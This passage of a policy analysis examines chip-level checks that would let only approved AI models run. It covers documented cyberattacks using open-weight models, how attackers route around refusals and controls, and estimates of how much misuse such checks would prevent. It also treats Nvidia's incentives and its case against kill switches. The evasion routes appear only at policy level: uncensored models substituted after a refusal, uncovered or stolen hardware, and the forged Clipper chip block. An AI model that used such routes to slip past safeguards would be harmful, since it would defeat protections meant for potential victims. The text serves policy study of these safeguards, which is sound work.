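The hardware requirement could also exclude some of the countries Gomes wants to help. Many of them run small models on conventional servers, while the best protection for large models requires recent Nvidia GPUs. Small locked models could still be practical. In a test Gomes reports, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters produced about 26 tokens a second inside Intel's CPU-based TEE, which is fast enough for a chat. But GPUs were on average 12 times as fast as CPUs across the models tested, and models that small are unlikely to be the ones that most need locking.

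Gomes accepts that older chips would escape the rules for years and compares this to the gradual removal of lead from petrol. The comparison understates the problem for models that are already trained. Each car that switched to unleaded petrol reduced pollution a little, but anyone with one older server could still run a model whose weights are unencrypted.

Gomes is more convincing about abuse of the controls. Whoever runs a key broker can cut off a customer for commercial or political reasons, and a hospital that depended on a locked model would have no copy to fall back on. Gomes proposes that several parties authorise any shutdown, that tamper-evident logs be public, that civil society groups have a formal role, and that the rules expire unless the authorities renew them. A key broker could adopt most of this without new hardware, for instance by requiring signatures from the developer,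 the custodian and an independent reviewer for any withdrawal. That would slow urgent withdrawals, but it would give customers less reason to prefer a model that nobody can take away.

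## How much misuse the check could reach

Encryption protects only models whose developers choose to use it. For every other open-weight model, a model-approval check can prevent misuse only if the attacker needs a chip that enforces the check. Attackers can rent GPUs from a cloud host, pay an inference service (a company that runs models and sells the answers), use their own machines, or steal computing capacity from someone else. There is little public evidence about which they choose, and nearly all of it concerns cyberattacks.

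### Where attackers ran open-weight models

Some of the evidence exists because attackers made mistakes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one operator's files after the operator's AI agent put them on the open internet. Cisco's equivalent team, Talos, collected prompt histories that hackers had left exposed. CrowdStrike, another security company, analysed four hacking groups' unprotected servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting.

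Other researchers watched unprotected model servers and recorded what attackers sent to them (Clark, *LLMjacking evolved*, 2026; Zenity Labs). The evidence on state hackers is less direct. It includes findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), and a summary of CrowdStrike's annual threat report in VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*.

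| Attackers | Open-weight model | Where it ran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fancy Bear, a Russian state group, 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Inference service (Hugging Face) | VPNCentral |
| A lone Chinese-speaking operator, May 2026 | DeepSeek | Inference service (DeepSeek's own API) | Unit 42 |
| Three separate operators, March to May 2026 | Unclear | Stolen capacity | Zenity Labs |
| The developer of an automated hacking tool, June 2026 | Requested Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models | Stolen capacity | Clark |
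| Four groups whose victims included Latin American health care and government bodies, May to August 2026 | DeepSeek, alongside Claude | Unclear | Bot Mutiny |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups, reported in August 2026 | DeepSeek and others | Unclear | Bloomberg |
| A Spanish-speaking attacker of Telegram apps, reported in 2026 | An "uncensored" model, probably open-weight | Unclear | Cisco Talos |

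None of these seven cases clearly involves the attacker's own machine or GPUs the attacker had rented, where a check at cloud hosts would work best. But this is weak evidence that either is rare, because researchers mostly find what leaves records. Inference services keep logs, and the tools people use with cloud models leave prompt histories, but a model on an attacker's own computer leaves traces only there. Even researchers who can see an attack may not see the model. TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model the state groups used, and Clark mentions a break-in in May whose model ran where the researchers couldn't see it.

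A chip might also have allowed several of these models. The operator that Unit 42 found used the version of DeepSeek served by the model's developer, which would have passed an integrity check. The hacking tool in Clark's account first requested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its safeguards removed, which a chip enforcing the check should refuse. But the other open-weight models it requested were ordinary ones with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough that a sensible scheme would probably exempt them.

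Hackers of every skill level mostly use closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and the four groups that CrowdStrike studied relied largely on Claude. The Axios story draws on Talos's prompt histories, which over-represent cloud models for the reason above, so open models are probably used more than it suggests. Even so, a check on open-weight models would not reach a large part of AI misuse.

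Making child sexual abuse material may be a more common misuse of open weights than cyberattacks. The modified image generators used for this are typically small enough to run on a gaming GPU, so much of this misuse probably happens at home, where a check at cloud hosts has no effect.

### How much hardware a model needs

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights stored in a 4-bit format, according to *Kimi K3*, the developer's description of the model. That gives 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 GB. Dividing by 80 GB per GPU gives 17.5, so the weights need at least 18 GPUs.

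The real figure is a little higher because the format, MXFP4, also stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Some parts of a model also usually stay at higher precision. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, puts the requirement at roughly 1.56 terabytes, or 20 GPUs, not counting memory for prompts.

| Model size | Weights at 4 bits each | Fewest 80 GB GPUs | Example of hardware that could hold it |
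|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | A laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1 | A desktop with two 24 GB gaming cards |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | One server with eight GPUs |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | 18 | Three servers with eight GPUs each |

A check at cloud hosts has the most influence over the largest models, because few people can run them at home. This is an advantage of the proposal, since the largest open-weight models are also the most capable.

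Memory is less of a barrier to someone who can wait. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, or about 52 GB at 4 bits each. A desktop computer could keep the whole model on a disk and read the weights it needed for each token. If the disk read 10 GB a second, each token would take about 5 seconds and a 1,000-token answer nearly an hour and a half. That would be too slow for an automated cyberattack, where the model might have to write a million tokens, which would take 60 days, but it might not bother somebody who wanted answers to a few technical questions.

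Renting is cheap by comparison. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with either of two older Claude models. Price won't keep many attackers away from large models, so a chip's refusal could make a difference if they couldn't run the models anywhere else.

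### How soon capability reaches ordinary computers

Open-weight models are still getting better at cyberattacks. In October 2026 the security research firm Irregular found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model.

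How much misuse the check could reach depends on how long a capability stays confined to models that need a data centre. For simple hacking, this period may already be over. A June 2026 article in Lawfare describes an attack in which somebody with little apparent skill used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, closed models from November and December 2025. It argues that the attacker could now automate the work just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. If so, the capability moved from frontier models to a private machine in about seven months.

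This is one informed judgement about straightforward attacks, and nobody reran the attack with the smaller model. Models capable of harder attacks will probably take longer to run on ordinary machines. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, stalled after step 11 of the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later completed once. AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed ones.

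The capabilities that the check protects against would therefore change over time. When a dangerous capability first appears in an open-weight model, the model may need several servers to run. Some months later, a smaller model can do the same thing on a desktop, and refusal by cloud hosts no longer prevents much misuse. Defenders could still use those months to fix the vulnerabilities that the larger model could find.

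### What would escape the check

Even a model that needs a data centre could run on many chips without the check:

- **Chips already in use.** A firmware update reaches these only if the owner installs it. Monfared and colleagues note that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep tamper-proof records of its use, and that the vendor can't see what happens to a GPU after shipping it.
- **Gaming GPUs and Apple computers.** A check limited to data-centre chips would exempt them by design. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics cores could use, far more than any gaming card has.
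- **Chips from vendors that don't take part.** Thunder Compute lists AMD's MI350X alongside Nvidia's B200 and B300 as chips that run Kimi K3 in its native format. If only Nvidia adopted the check, a host could switch to AMD.
- **Chinese chips.** Kimi K3 was compatible with Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 and a platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C by the day after its weights came out, as Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports. A rule that only American vendors followed would miss both.
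- **Hosts outside the rule.** These include foreign cloud companies and ordinary servers whose owners have left them open to strangers.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 exposed model servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Most appeared only some of the time, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The servers run Ollama, a popular program for serving models locally, which doesn't require a password by default.

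Most of these servers probably run small models. In an earlier scan of about 10,600 servers, reported in Censys' *Ollama Drama*, 87% of the running models took up 10 GB or less and about 1% took up more than 50 GB. If each server in the later core ran one model and the same proportions held, around 260 would have a model above 50 GB. An attacker would therefore have a hard time finding something like Kimi K3 this way, but could choose from thousands of servers running small models.

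Attackers can also buy access to servers that others have found and broken into. Cohen and Fogel (2026, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*) recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems in December 2025 and January 2026, as part of a campaign whose operators sold access to the systems they broke into.

### A simple estimate

A rough formula combines these points:

share of misuse prevented = h × r × (1 − s)

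Here h is the share of harmful use of open-weight models that happens on chips with the check, and r is the chance that such a chip refuses a harmful job. That chance depends on what the approval certifies and how well the chip recognises models. The last term, s, is the share of refused users who succeed some other way, for example on another host, with a smaller model or by tricking a closed model.

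Suppose h is 0.6, r is 0.8 and s is 0.5. Out of 100 harmful uses, 60 happen on covered chips. The chips refuse 48 of these, but 24 of the refused users succeed elsewhere. The check prevents the other 24, or 24% of the total. Nobody has measured any of the three inputs, so the table shows results for a range of values.

| Assumption | h | r | s | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24% |
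| Chips refuse every harmful job | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Fewer refused users succeed elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 36% |
| Most refused users succeed elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Little misuse takes place on covered chips | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
| All three inputs are favourable | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 57% |
| All three inputs are unfavourable | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1% |

Perfect refusal raises the starting figure by only 6 percentage points, while halving the share of users who succeed elsewhere raises it by 12. A government might therefore gain more by persuading other hosts and vendors to join than by improving recognition. This would not hold if recognition were very poor to begin with, because the three factors are multiplied together and a low value for any of them keeps the result low.

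The starting point looks optimistic if only Western cloud hosts enforced the check. In the documented cases, attackers often used services and servers that such a rule wouldn't cover, and many had alternatives ready. The operator in Unit 42's case had set up access to Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models as well as DeepSeek, and had tried Western tools. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some requests, and the company disabled an account it linked to the campaign, but the operator could still use DeepSeek.

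The formula also covers only open-weight misuse. If open-weight models accounted for a third of all AI misuse, preventing 24% of that third would prevent 8% of the total.

### Casual criminals, skilled groups and states

A single value for s doesn't show the large differences between attackers. Cisco Talos found that existing skill largely determined what attackers achieved with AI. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked but couldn't improve them much, while experts built sophisticated tools for breaking into systems. Skill should also affect how easily an attacker gets around a refusal.

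A casual criminal who rents a GPU and sees an error message may give up, or may download a small model to a laptop and get worse help. Such a model would be easy to find. Alger (2026) reports that researchers counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of those downloads were probably harmless or automatic. A host could also stop some casual criminals by checking their accounts, even without a check on the chip.

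The check would hinder skilled groups less. The Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's report first used a model that refused to look for weaknesses in an app on Telegram, a messaging service. The attacker then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work, and in at least one case the resulting agent copied a database with records of over 1,300 users. A chip check would block the uncensored model only if the attacker ran it on a covered machine. A group that could build such an agent could probably also find a host that didn't enforce the rule.

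States have the most ways around the check, because they can buy chips it doesn't cover, run their own data centres and employ people who can attack the hardware. China's state hackers could also use Chinese chips. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware, though other causes may have contributed. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that such attacks may also become harder to detect.

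But states don't always use their own equipment. Fancy Bear's malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, perhaps because traffic to a popular website attracts little attention. A refusal there would have inconvenienced the hackers, but Russia could have moved the same model to its own server.

The next table uses separate made-up inputs for each kind of attacker, along with the assumption that casual criminals cause most incidents but only a fifth of the harm.

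| Attacker | h | r | s | Misuse prevented | Share of incidents | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual criminal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 24% | 90% | 20% |
| Skilled group | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% | 9% | 50% |
| State | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.03% | 1% | 30% |

With these numbers, the check would prevent about 22% of incidents but only 8% of the harm. The exact figures mean little, but under most plausible inputs the check would prevent a smaller share of the harm than of the incidents, because the attackers who can do the most damage are usually the best at finding a chip without the check. A government that judged the check by the number of refusals or arrests would overestimate its value.

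### Whether partial coverage is worth having

The formula is unfair to the check in one respect, because it counts a refused attacker who eventually succeeds as a complete failure. An attacker who has to move may lose weeks, pay more or end up with a worse model. Scale matters a great deal in cybercrime. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, and its operator tried to attack over 460 systems. If a refusal pushed such an operator onto hardware a tenth as fast, the automated part of the campaign could examine only about a tenth as many targets in the same time. (The AI's own attacks all failed, and the confirmed damage came from attacks the operator ran by hand.)

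Moving to stolen servers can also expose an attacker. SentinelOne, SentinelLABS's parent company, points out in SecurityWeek that these servers are attractive because somebody else pays for the electricity and hardware. But an attacker can't easily tell a careless owner's server from a researcher's decoy. Zenity Labs' decoys recorded one operator aiming an automated hacking agent at a French auction site and blocked the attempt. If attackers used stolen servers more, researchers would have more chances to record and block attacks, but more victims would also pay for the computing behind them.

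These benefits are much weaker against biological weapons. A criminal who sends a million phishing messages needs scale, but a group planning a biological attack may need only a few good answers and one success. It could wait an hour and a half for each reply. The help could be substantial. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones overall. Anthropic (2026) reports that it disrupted biological misuse, among other activity, on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026. The developer of a downloaded model can't look for such activity, so nobody knows how much of it takes place on open-weight models.

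Partial prevention is useful even if one attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the world could expect an average of 0.1 successful biological attacks over a decade without the check, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5%. Preventing 24% of them would lower that chance to about 7.3%, a worthwhile reduction. If the world could expect three attacks, the same check would lower the chance only from 95% to 90%. The argument that one success may be enough is therefore strongest when many capable groups are trying.

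But 24% is probably far too high for this kind of attacker. A group with the laboratory skills to use the model's answers could buy a few used GPUs, and would have good reason to avoid a host that might notice it. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data suits this threat better, because it works whatever chip the model runs on.

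## What chip vendors gain and lose

A model-approval check depends on chip vendors to build it, and they currently have little reason to. A vendor would pay for the check and might lose customers over it, while most of the benefit would go to potential victims of AI misuse, who mostly don't buy AI chips. Nvidia's decision matters most because it sells so many AI chips, and it has publicly argued against built-in controls.

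### How open-weight models sell chips

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data-centre figure into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. Sales to the smaller clouds and enterprises nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%.

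Open-weight models probably help Nvidia most with those smaller customers. When a company uses a closed model through an API, the model's developer or host chooses the chips, which may be Google's or Amazon's own. A company that downloads an open-weight model has to buy or rent chips to run it, and these are often Nvidia's.

Nvidia therefore gives models away. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the company has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and contributes more open models and data there than anyone else. He was announcing a $12.93 billion agreement to buy the site. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. Nvidia presumably expects much of the return to come from chip sales. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone,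 2026) describes the deal as a bet that open-source AI will drive growth as major customers become competitors.

Nvidia's advertising also promises customers control over their models. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, the first of a new family of open models, for early 2027, with the slogan "own your own intelligence" (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*). The same day, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) promoted clusters of up to eight DGX Spark desktop computers. Customers can use them to run very large open models without paying per token, and can fine-tune models on their own data. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) made a similar pitch to European organisations in October.

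A strict allowlist would undercut this pitch, because customers who bought Nvidia's machine to adapt models couldn't run the adapted models until someone else had reviewed them.

Nvidia also benefits from other developers' open models, including Chinese ones. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Republican Representative John Moolenaar says that Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support and proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a product for businesses to run on Nvidia hardware. Moolenaar meant this as criticism, but the proposal makes commercial sense because a popular model that runs well on Nvidia's chips helps sell them.

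In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee dated 3 December, Huang defended open models, writing that they are important to America's freedom to innovate and can help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety. The point about research is true, but Nvidia's commercial interest would lead it to defend open models anyway.

### What the check would cost

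Lost sales would probably be the largest cost. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, is about 75%. If the check drove away 1% of those sales, Nvidia would lose about $3.2 billion in gross profit a year. Designing and maintaining the check would be cheap by comparison. Even 200 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about a thirtieth as much. (The 1% and the engineering figures are invented.)

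For now, though, vendors might lose almost no sales. Nvidia said on its November earnings call that customers were renewing leases on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). When chips are this scarce, another buyer would probably take any chip a customer turned down because of the check.

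That protection would disappear if the shortage ended. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a fall in demand could leave it paying for parts it couldn't use. High prices for Hopper chips give owners a reason to keep them running. These chips would compete with new ones that had the check, unless Nvidia persuaded their owners to install the check as a firmware update.

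If only one vendor added the check, it would also help its rivals. Nvidia customers who disliked the check, for example, could switch to AMD, whose chips already run Kimi K3. Switching is expensive because so much software depends on Nvidia's CUDA, and that dependence is one of Nvidia's main advantages. But a customer that had paid to rewrite its software for AMD's chips might not come back, even if Nvidia later dropped the check.

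Vendors would also have to deal with wrong refusals. If Nvidia's chips checked 10 million model loads a day and wrongly refused one in 10,000, there would be 1,000 failures a day, some of them in hospitals and banks. Customers would probably call Nvidia first, even if a government institute or private certifier had withheld the approval. A vendor could reduce failures by letting customers override the check, but attackers would use the override too.

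The cost of distrust abroad is harder to estimate. In 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia's executives over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits. Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny* describes the summons as a response to an American proposal for new requirements on chips, so the proposal was enough to cause trouble for Nvidia whether or not a backdoor existed.

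Tom's Hardware reports that an Nvidia revenue forecast would have been roughly $8 billion higher if H20 sales had not stopped. This figure indicates how much the Chinese market was worth, but it doesn't measure the cost of distrust, because American restrictions caused the halt. A check that let an American authority decide which models could run would give Beijing a better reason for suspicion than the H20 did, especially if the authority refused Chinese models. European customers who buy chips to control their own infrastructure might also object.

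### What a vendor could get in return

The US government could reward vendors by letting them sell chips with the check in countries where it now restricts sales, but recent experience with China suggests this would be worth little there. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Two months later a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In November 2026 Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China.

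Permission to sell might be worth more in countries that want American chips but that the US government suspects of passing them on to China. However, a model check wouldn't resolve that suspicion, because it tests which model a chip runs and not where the chip is.

Protection from liability has a similar problem. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes Nvidia's warning to investors that legal violations could bring fines, criminal sanctions against its officers and bans on some of its business. The letter is about chip smuggling, and a model check would do little to defend Nvidia against a smuggling accusation. The check could also create new liability, because someone harmed by a model that passed it could argue that Nvidia had taken responsibility for blocking dangerous models and had done it badly.

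Nvidia could gain more easily from lock-in. If publishers had to prepare their models for Nvidia's check, they might put less work into supporting other chips. Nvidia already signs the models in its own catalogue. Once it owned Hugging Face, it could also offer approval when publishers uploaded a model. But Huang has promised that Hugging Face will support every model builder and that developers won't need Nvidia's chips to use it. If Nvidia tied approvals to its own hardware, it would break the spirit of that promise and give competition authorities a reason to investigate. Nvidia also needs lock-in less than any of its rivals do.

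The last possible gain is avoiding harsher rules. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security. A company under this pressure might well offer a voluntary safeguard. But these senators are angry about chips reaching China, so Nvidia would do better to offer them chip tracking than a check on models.

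### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Soon after the meeting with Chinese officials, Nvidia published its fullest argument against built-in controls, simultaneously in English and Chinese. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Tom's Hardware attributes to chief security officer David Reber Jr., responds to proposals for controls that could disable GPUs remotely without their owners' knowledge or consent.

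Reber points out that GPUs are used in systems such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management. He argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring down a system. A kill switch would create a single point of failure, because anyone who found a flaw in it could attack every chip that had the switch. He also argues that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology. He compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, but he accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

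His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt phone calls while leaving investigators a way to listen:

1. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in escrow, meaning that it stored the key for later use.
2. During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data that identified it.
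3. Investigators with legal authority could use this block to find the right key and decrypt the call.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the extra block, which let them keep the strong encryption and shut investigators out. Few people bought devices with the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it. Reber argues that the system created weaknesses an adversary could exploit and that government access undermined users' confidence. Blaze's attack, however, let users escape the control without giving outsiders access, so for a model-approval check it is mainly a warning about evasion.

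Many of Reber's objections depend on remote control, which a model check doesn't need. The chip could verify each model's approval itself without sending data to anyone. The table compares a remote kill switch with two versions of this local check, one with permanent approvals and one with approvals that expire unless the authority renews them.

| Objection | Remote kill switch | Local check, permanent approvals | Local check, expiring approvals |
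|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider could stop legitimate work | Yes, by sending a command | Not through the approvals | Yes, by disrupting renewals |
| Someone could steal the key | The thief can disable chips | The thief can approve any model | The thief can approve any model |
| A design flaw could stop legitimate work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It could operate without the owner's knowledge | Yes | Not if the vendor publishes the rules | Not if the vendor publishes the rules |
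| The owner can't turn it off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stolen key does much less damage if the check is local. The thief could approve dangerous models, but chips without any check already run those. Nvidia's chips already have a single point of failure, because the H100 accepts only signed firmware. Anyone who stole Nvidia's signing key could write firmware that disabled the chip, if they could get it installed. Nvidia accepts this risk because signed firmware protects its customers.

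Reber's argument about consent still applies, because owners couldn't turn off a compulsory local check any more than they could turn off a kill switch. His concern about faults also applies, because a bug in the check could stop legitimate models from loading on every chip with the same firmware, including chips in hospitals. Once the vendor had built a way to refuse models, a government could order the vendor to refuse others for political reasons. Publishing the rules would make such an order visible but wouldn't prevent it.

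Permanent approvals address most of Nvidia's objections to remote control, but an authority that wanted to withdraw dangerous models would prefer approvals that expire. A distant organisation could then stop a customer's work by not renewing them, which is fairly close to what Reber means by a kill switch, even if the chip never receives a command.

### The restrictions Nvidia already uses

Nvidia restricts how customers use its products when this helps its business. Customers need a paid software licence to divide a GPU among several virtual machines, and the software slows virtual machines that lack one. The licence for Nvidia's gaming drivers forbids most use in data centres, which steers companies towards more expensive chips. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter cut the speed of cryptocurrency mining on cards that people had bought outright.

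Nvidia can't use any of these restrictions to turn off a chip remotely, so none of them is a kill switch, and the rule about gaming cards is only a contract term. But the limiter in particular conflicts with the idea that owners should control what their hardware does. Nvidia seems willing to accept restrictions it has chosen itself but opposed to ones a government might impose.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is more consistent with Reber's argument because customers choose whether to use it. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. That month, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional update that could use the GPU's confidential-computing features to indicate which country a chip was in.

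Nvidia's account of the software's purpose has since changed. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling, and Nvidia didn't answer directly. In its statement, Nvidia called the known diversion of chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Less than two months later, Huang testified about Fleet Intelligence and presented it as technology for detecting and preventing smuggling. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he also said at the hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

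Political pressure can change what Nvidia is willing to offer. But a smuggler won't install an optional tool, and a malicious user would likewise leave an optional model check switched off.

### What Nvidia reportedly said about tracking

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately accepted it could track its chips. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, he said Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but reacted to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

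Other evidence supports the basic claim, although Foster cosponsors the bill, there is no written record, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips, and independent experts agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100s. Trade associations reply that the technology first needs validation at a global scale, but the campaign group points out that this would require deploying it.

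This dispute is a reason to be sceptical when a vendor or its trade association calls a safeguard infeasible, but it is much weaker evidence that a model check is feasible. A tracked chip has one built-in identity, and the regulator needs to know only its rough location, such as which country it is in. A suspicious result can lead to an inspection while the chip keeps working. A model has no built-in identity, and each mistake by a model check either stops a customer's work or lets a dangerous model run.

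Foster next plans to seek a law requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip can connect. Licensing is harder than tracking chips but easier than judging a model, because it applies to the chip and its owner. If Congress passed such a law, vendors would have to build some of the protected hardware that a model check needs, so adding that check later would cost them less.

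### What would change the calculation

Export conditions would probably have the most effect. If the US government required every advanced AI chip sold abroad to check that a model was approved, AMD couldn't win Nvidia's foreign customers by leaving the check out, but Huawei could. US vendors would therefore lose the most sales where Chinese chips were a realistic alternative. The government would also have to decide whether the check fit its other plans. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft Chip Security Act would prohibit features that disable a chip's functions without due process.

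Government purchasing could create demand for chips that run only approved models, even without a general rule requiring them. An agency might require its cloud hosts to run its models only on such chips, and the hosts would then ask Nvidia for the feature. But the hosts could meet the requirement with a separate group of servers and keep using ordinary chips in the rest.

**Liability** would have to be very large to motivate vendors by itself. Suppose again that the check cost Nvidia $3.2 billion a year in gross profit, and that it prevented 24% of the harm for which Nvidia was liable, the starting estimate for misuse prevented. The check would save Nvidia money only if Nvidia's liability without it exceeded about $13 billion a year. A law that exempted vendors from liability if they built the check would be a much stronger incentive, because it would remove all of their liability rather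 than about a quarter.

**Large customers** may be the most realistic source of pressure on vendors. Hyperscalers provide 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so if several of them asked for a locked mode that ran only approved models, Nvidia would have a good reason to build one. It could sell the mode as a security feature and leave it off for everyone else. This would avoid most of the lost sales, foreign distrust and blame for wrong refusals, and it would satisfy Reber's condition that the owner stays in control. But the mode would restrict only the hosts that chose to turn it on, and attackers could rent from the others.

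## What cloud hosts and open-weight users gain and lose

Whether a cloud host would turn on a mode that runs only approved models depends largely on what it sells. An inference service runs a catalogue of models on its own machines and charges for their output, while a machine host rents out servers and lets customers load whatever they like. Many large cloud companies do both.

A cloud host often can't see what its customers run, and under confidential computing it isn't supposed to. A chip-level check for approved models would add the most control there, but the host would also lose more, because many customers rent machines specifically to run their own models.

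### How much business depends on open weights

The best public data on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 23%, although the number of tokens they handled was still growing.

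These figures don't measure quite the same thing. The July figure leaves out closed models from other developers, so the open-weight share could be well below 77%. OpenRouter also attracts customers who like to switch models, and it doesn't record what companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models probably have a smaller share of the whole market, but the change is large enough that hosts would notice if a rule removed many of these models.

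Much of the appeal of open models is their low price. In the 2025 data, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, a company that used 10 billion tokens a month would pay $18,600 for closed models or $2,300 for open ones. If the check refused its open model, the company could switch to an approved open model and lose little. It would pay the full difference, $16,300 a month, only if no approved open model could do the job.

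A small approval fee might not drive away many customers. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own usage study, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But this figure comes from comparing different models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of raising one model's price. The study also found that open models were mostly used for cheap, high-volume work, where customers may be more sensitive to price than the average suggests.

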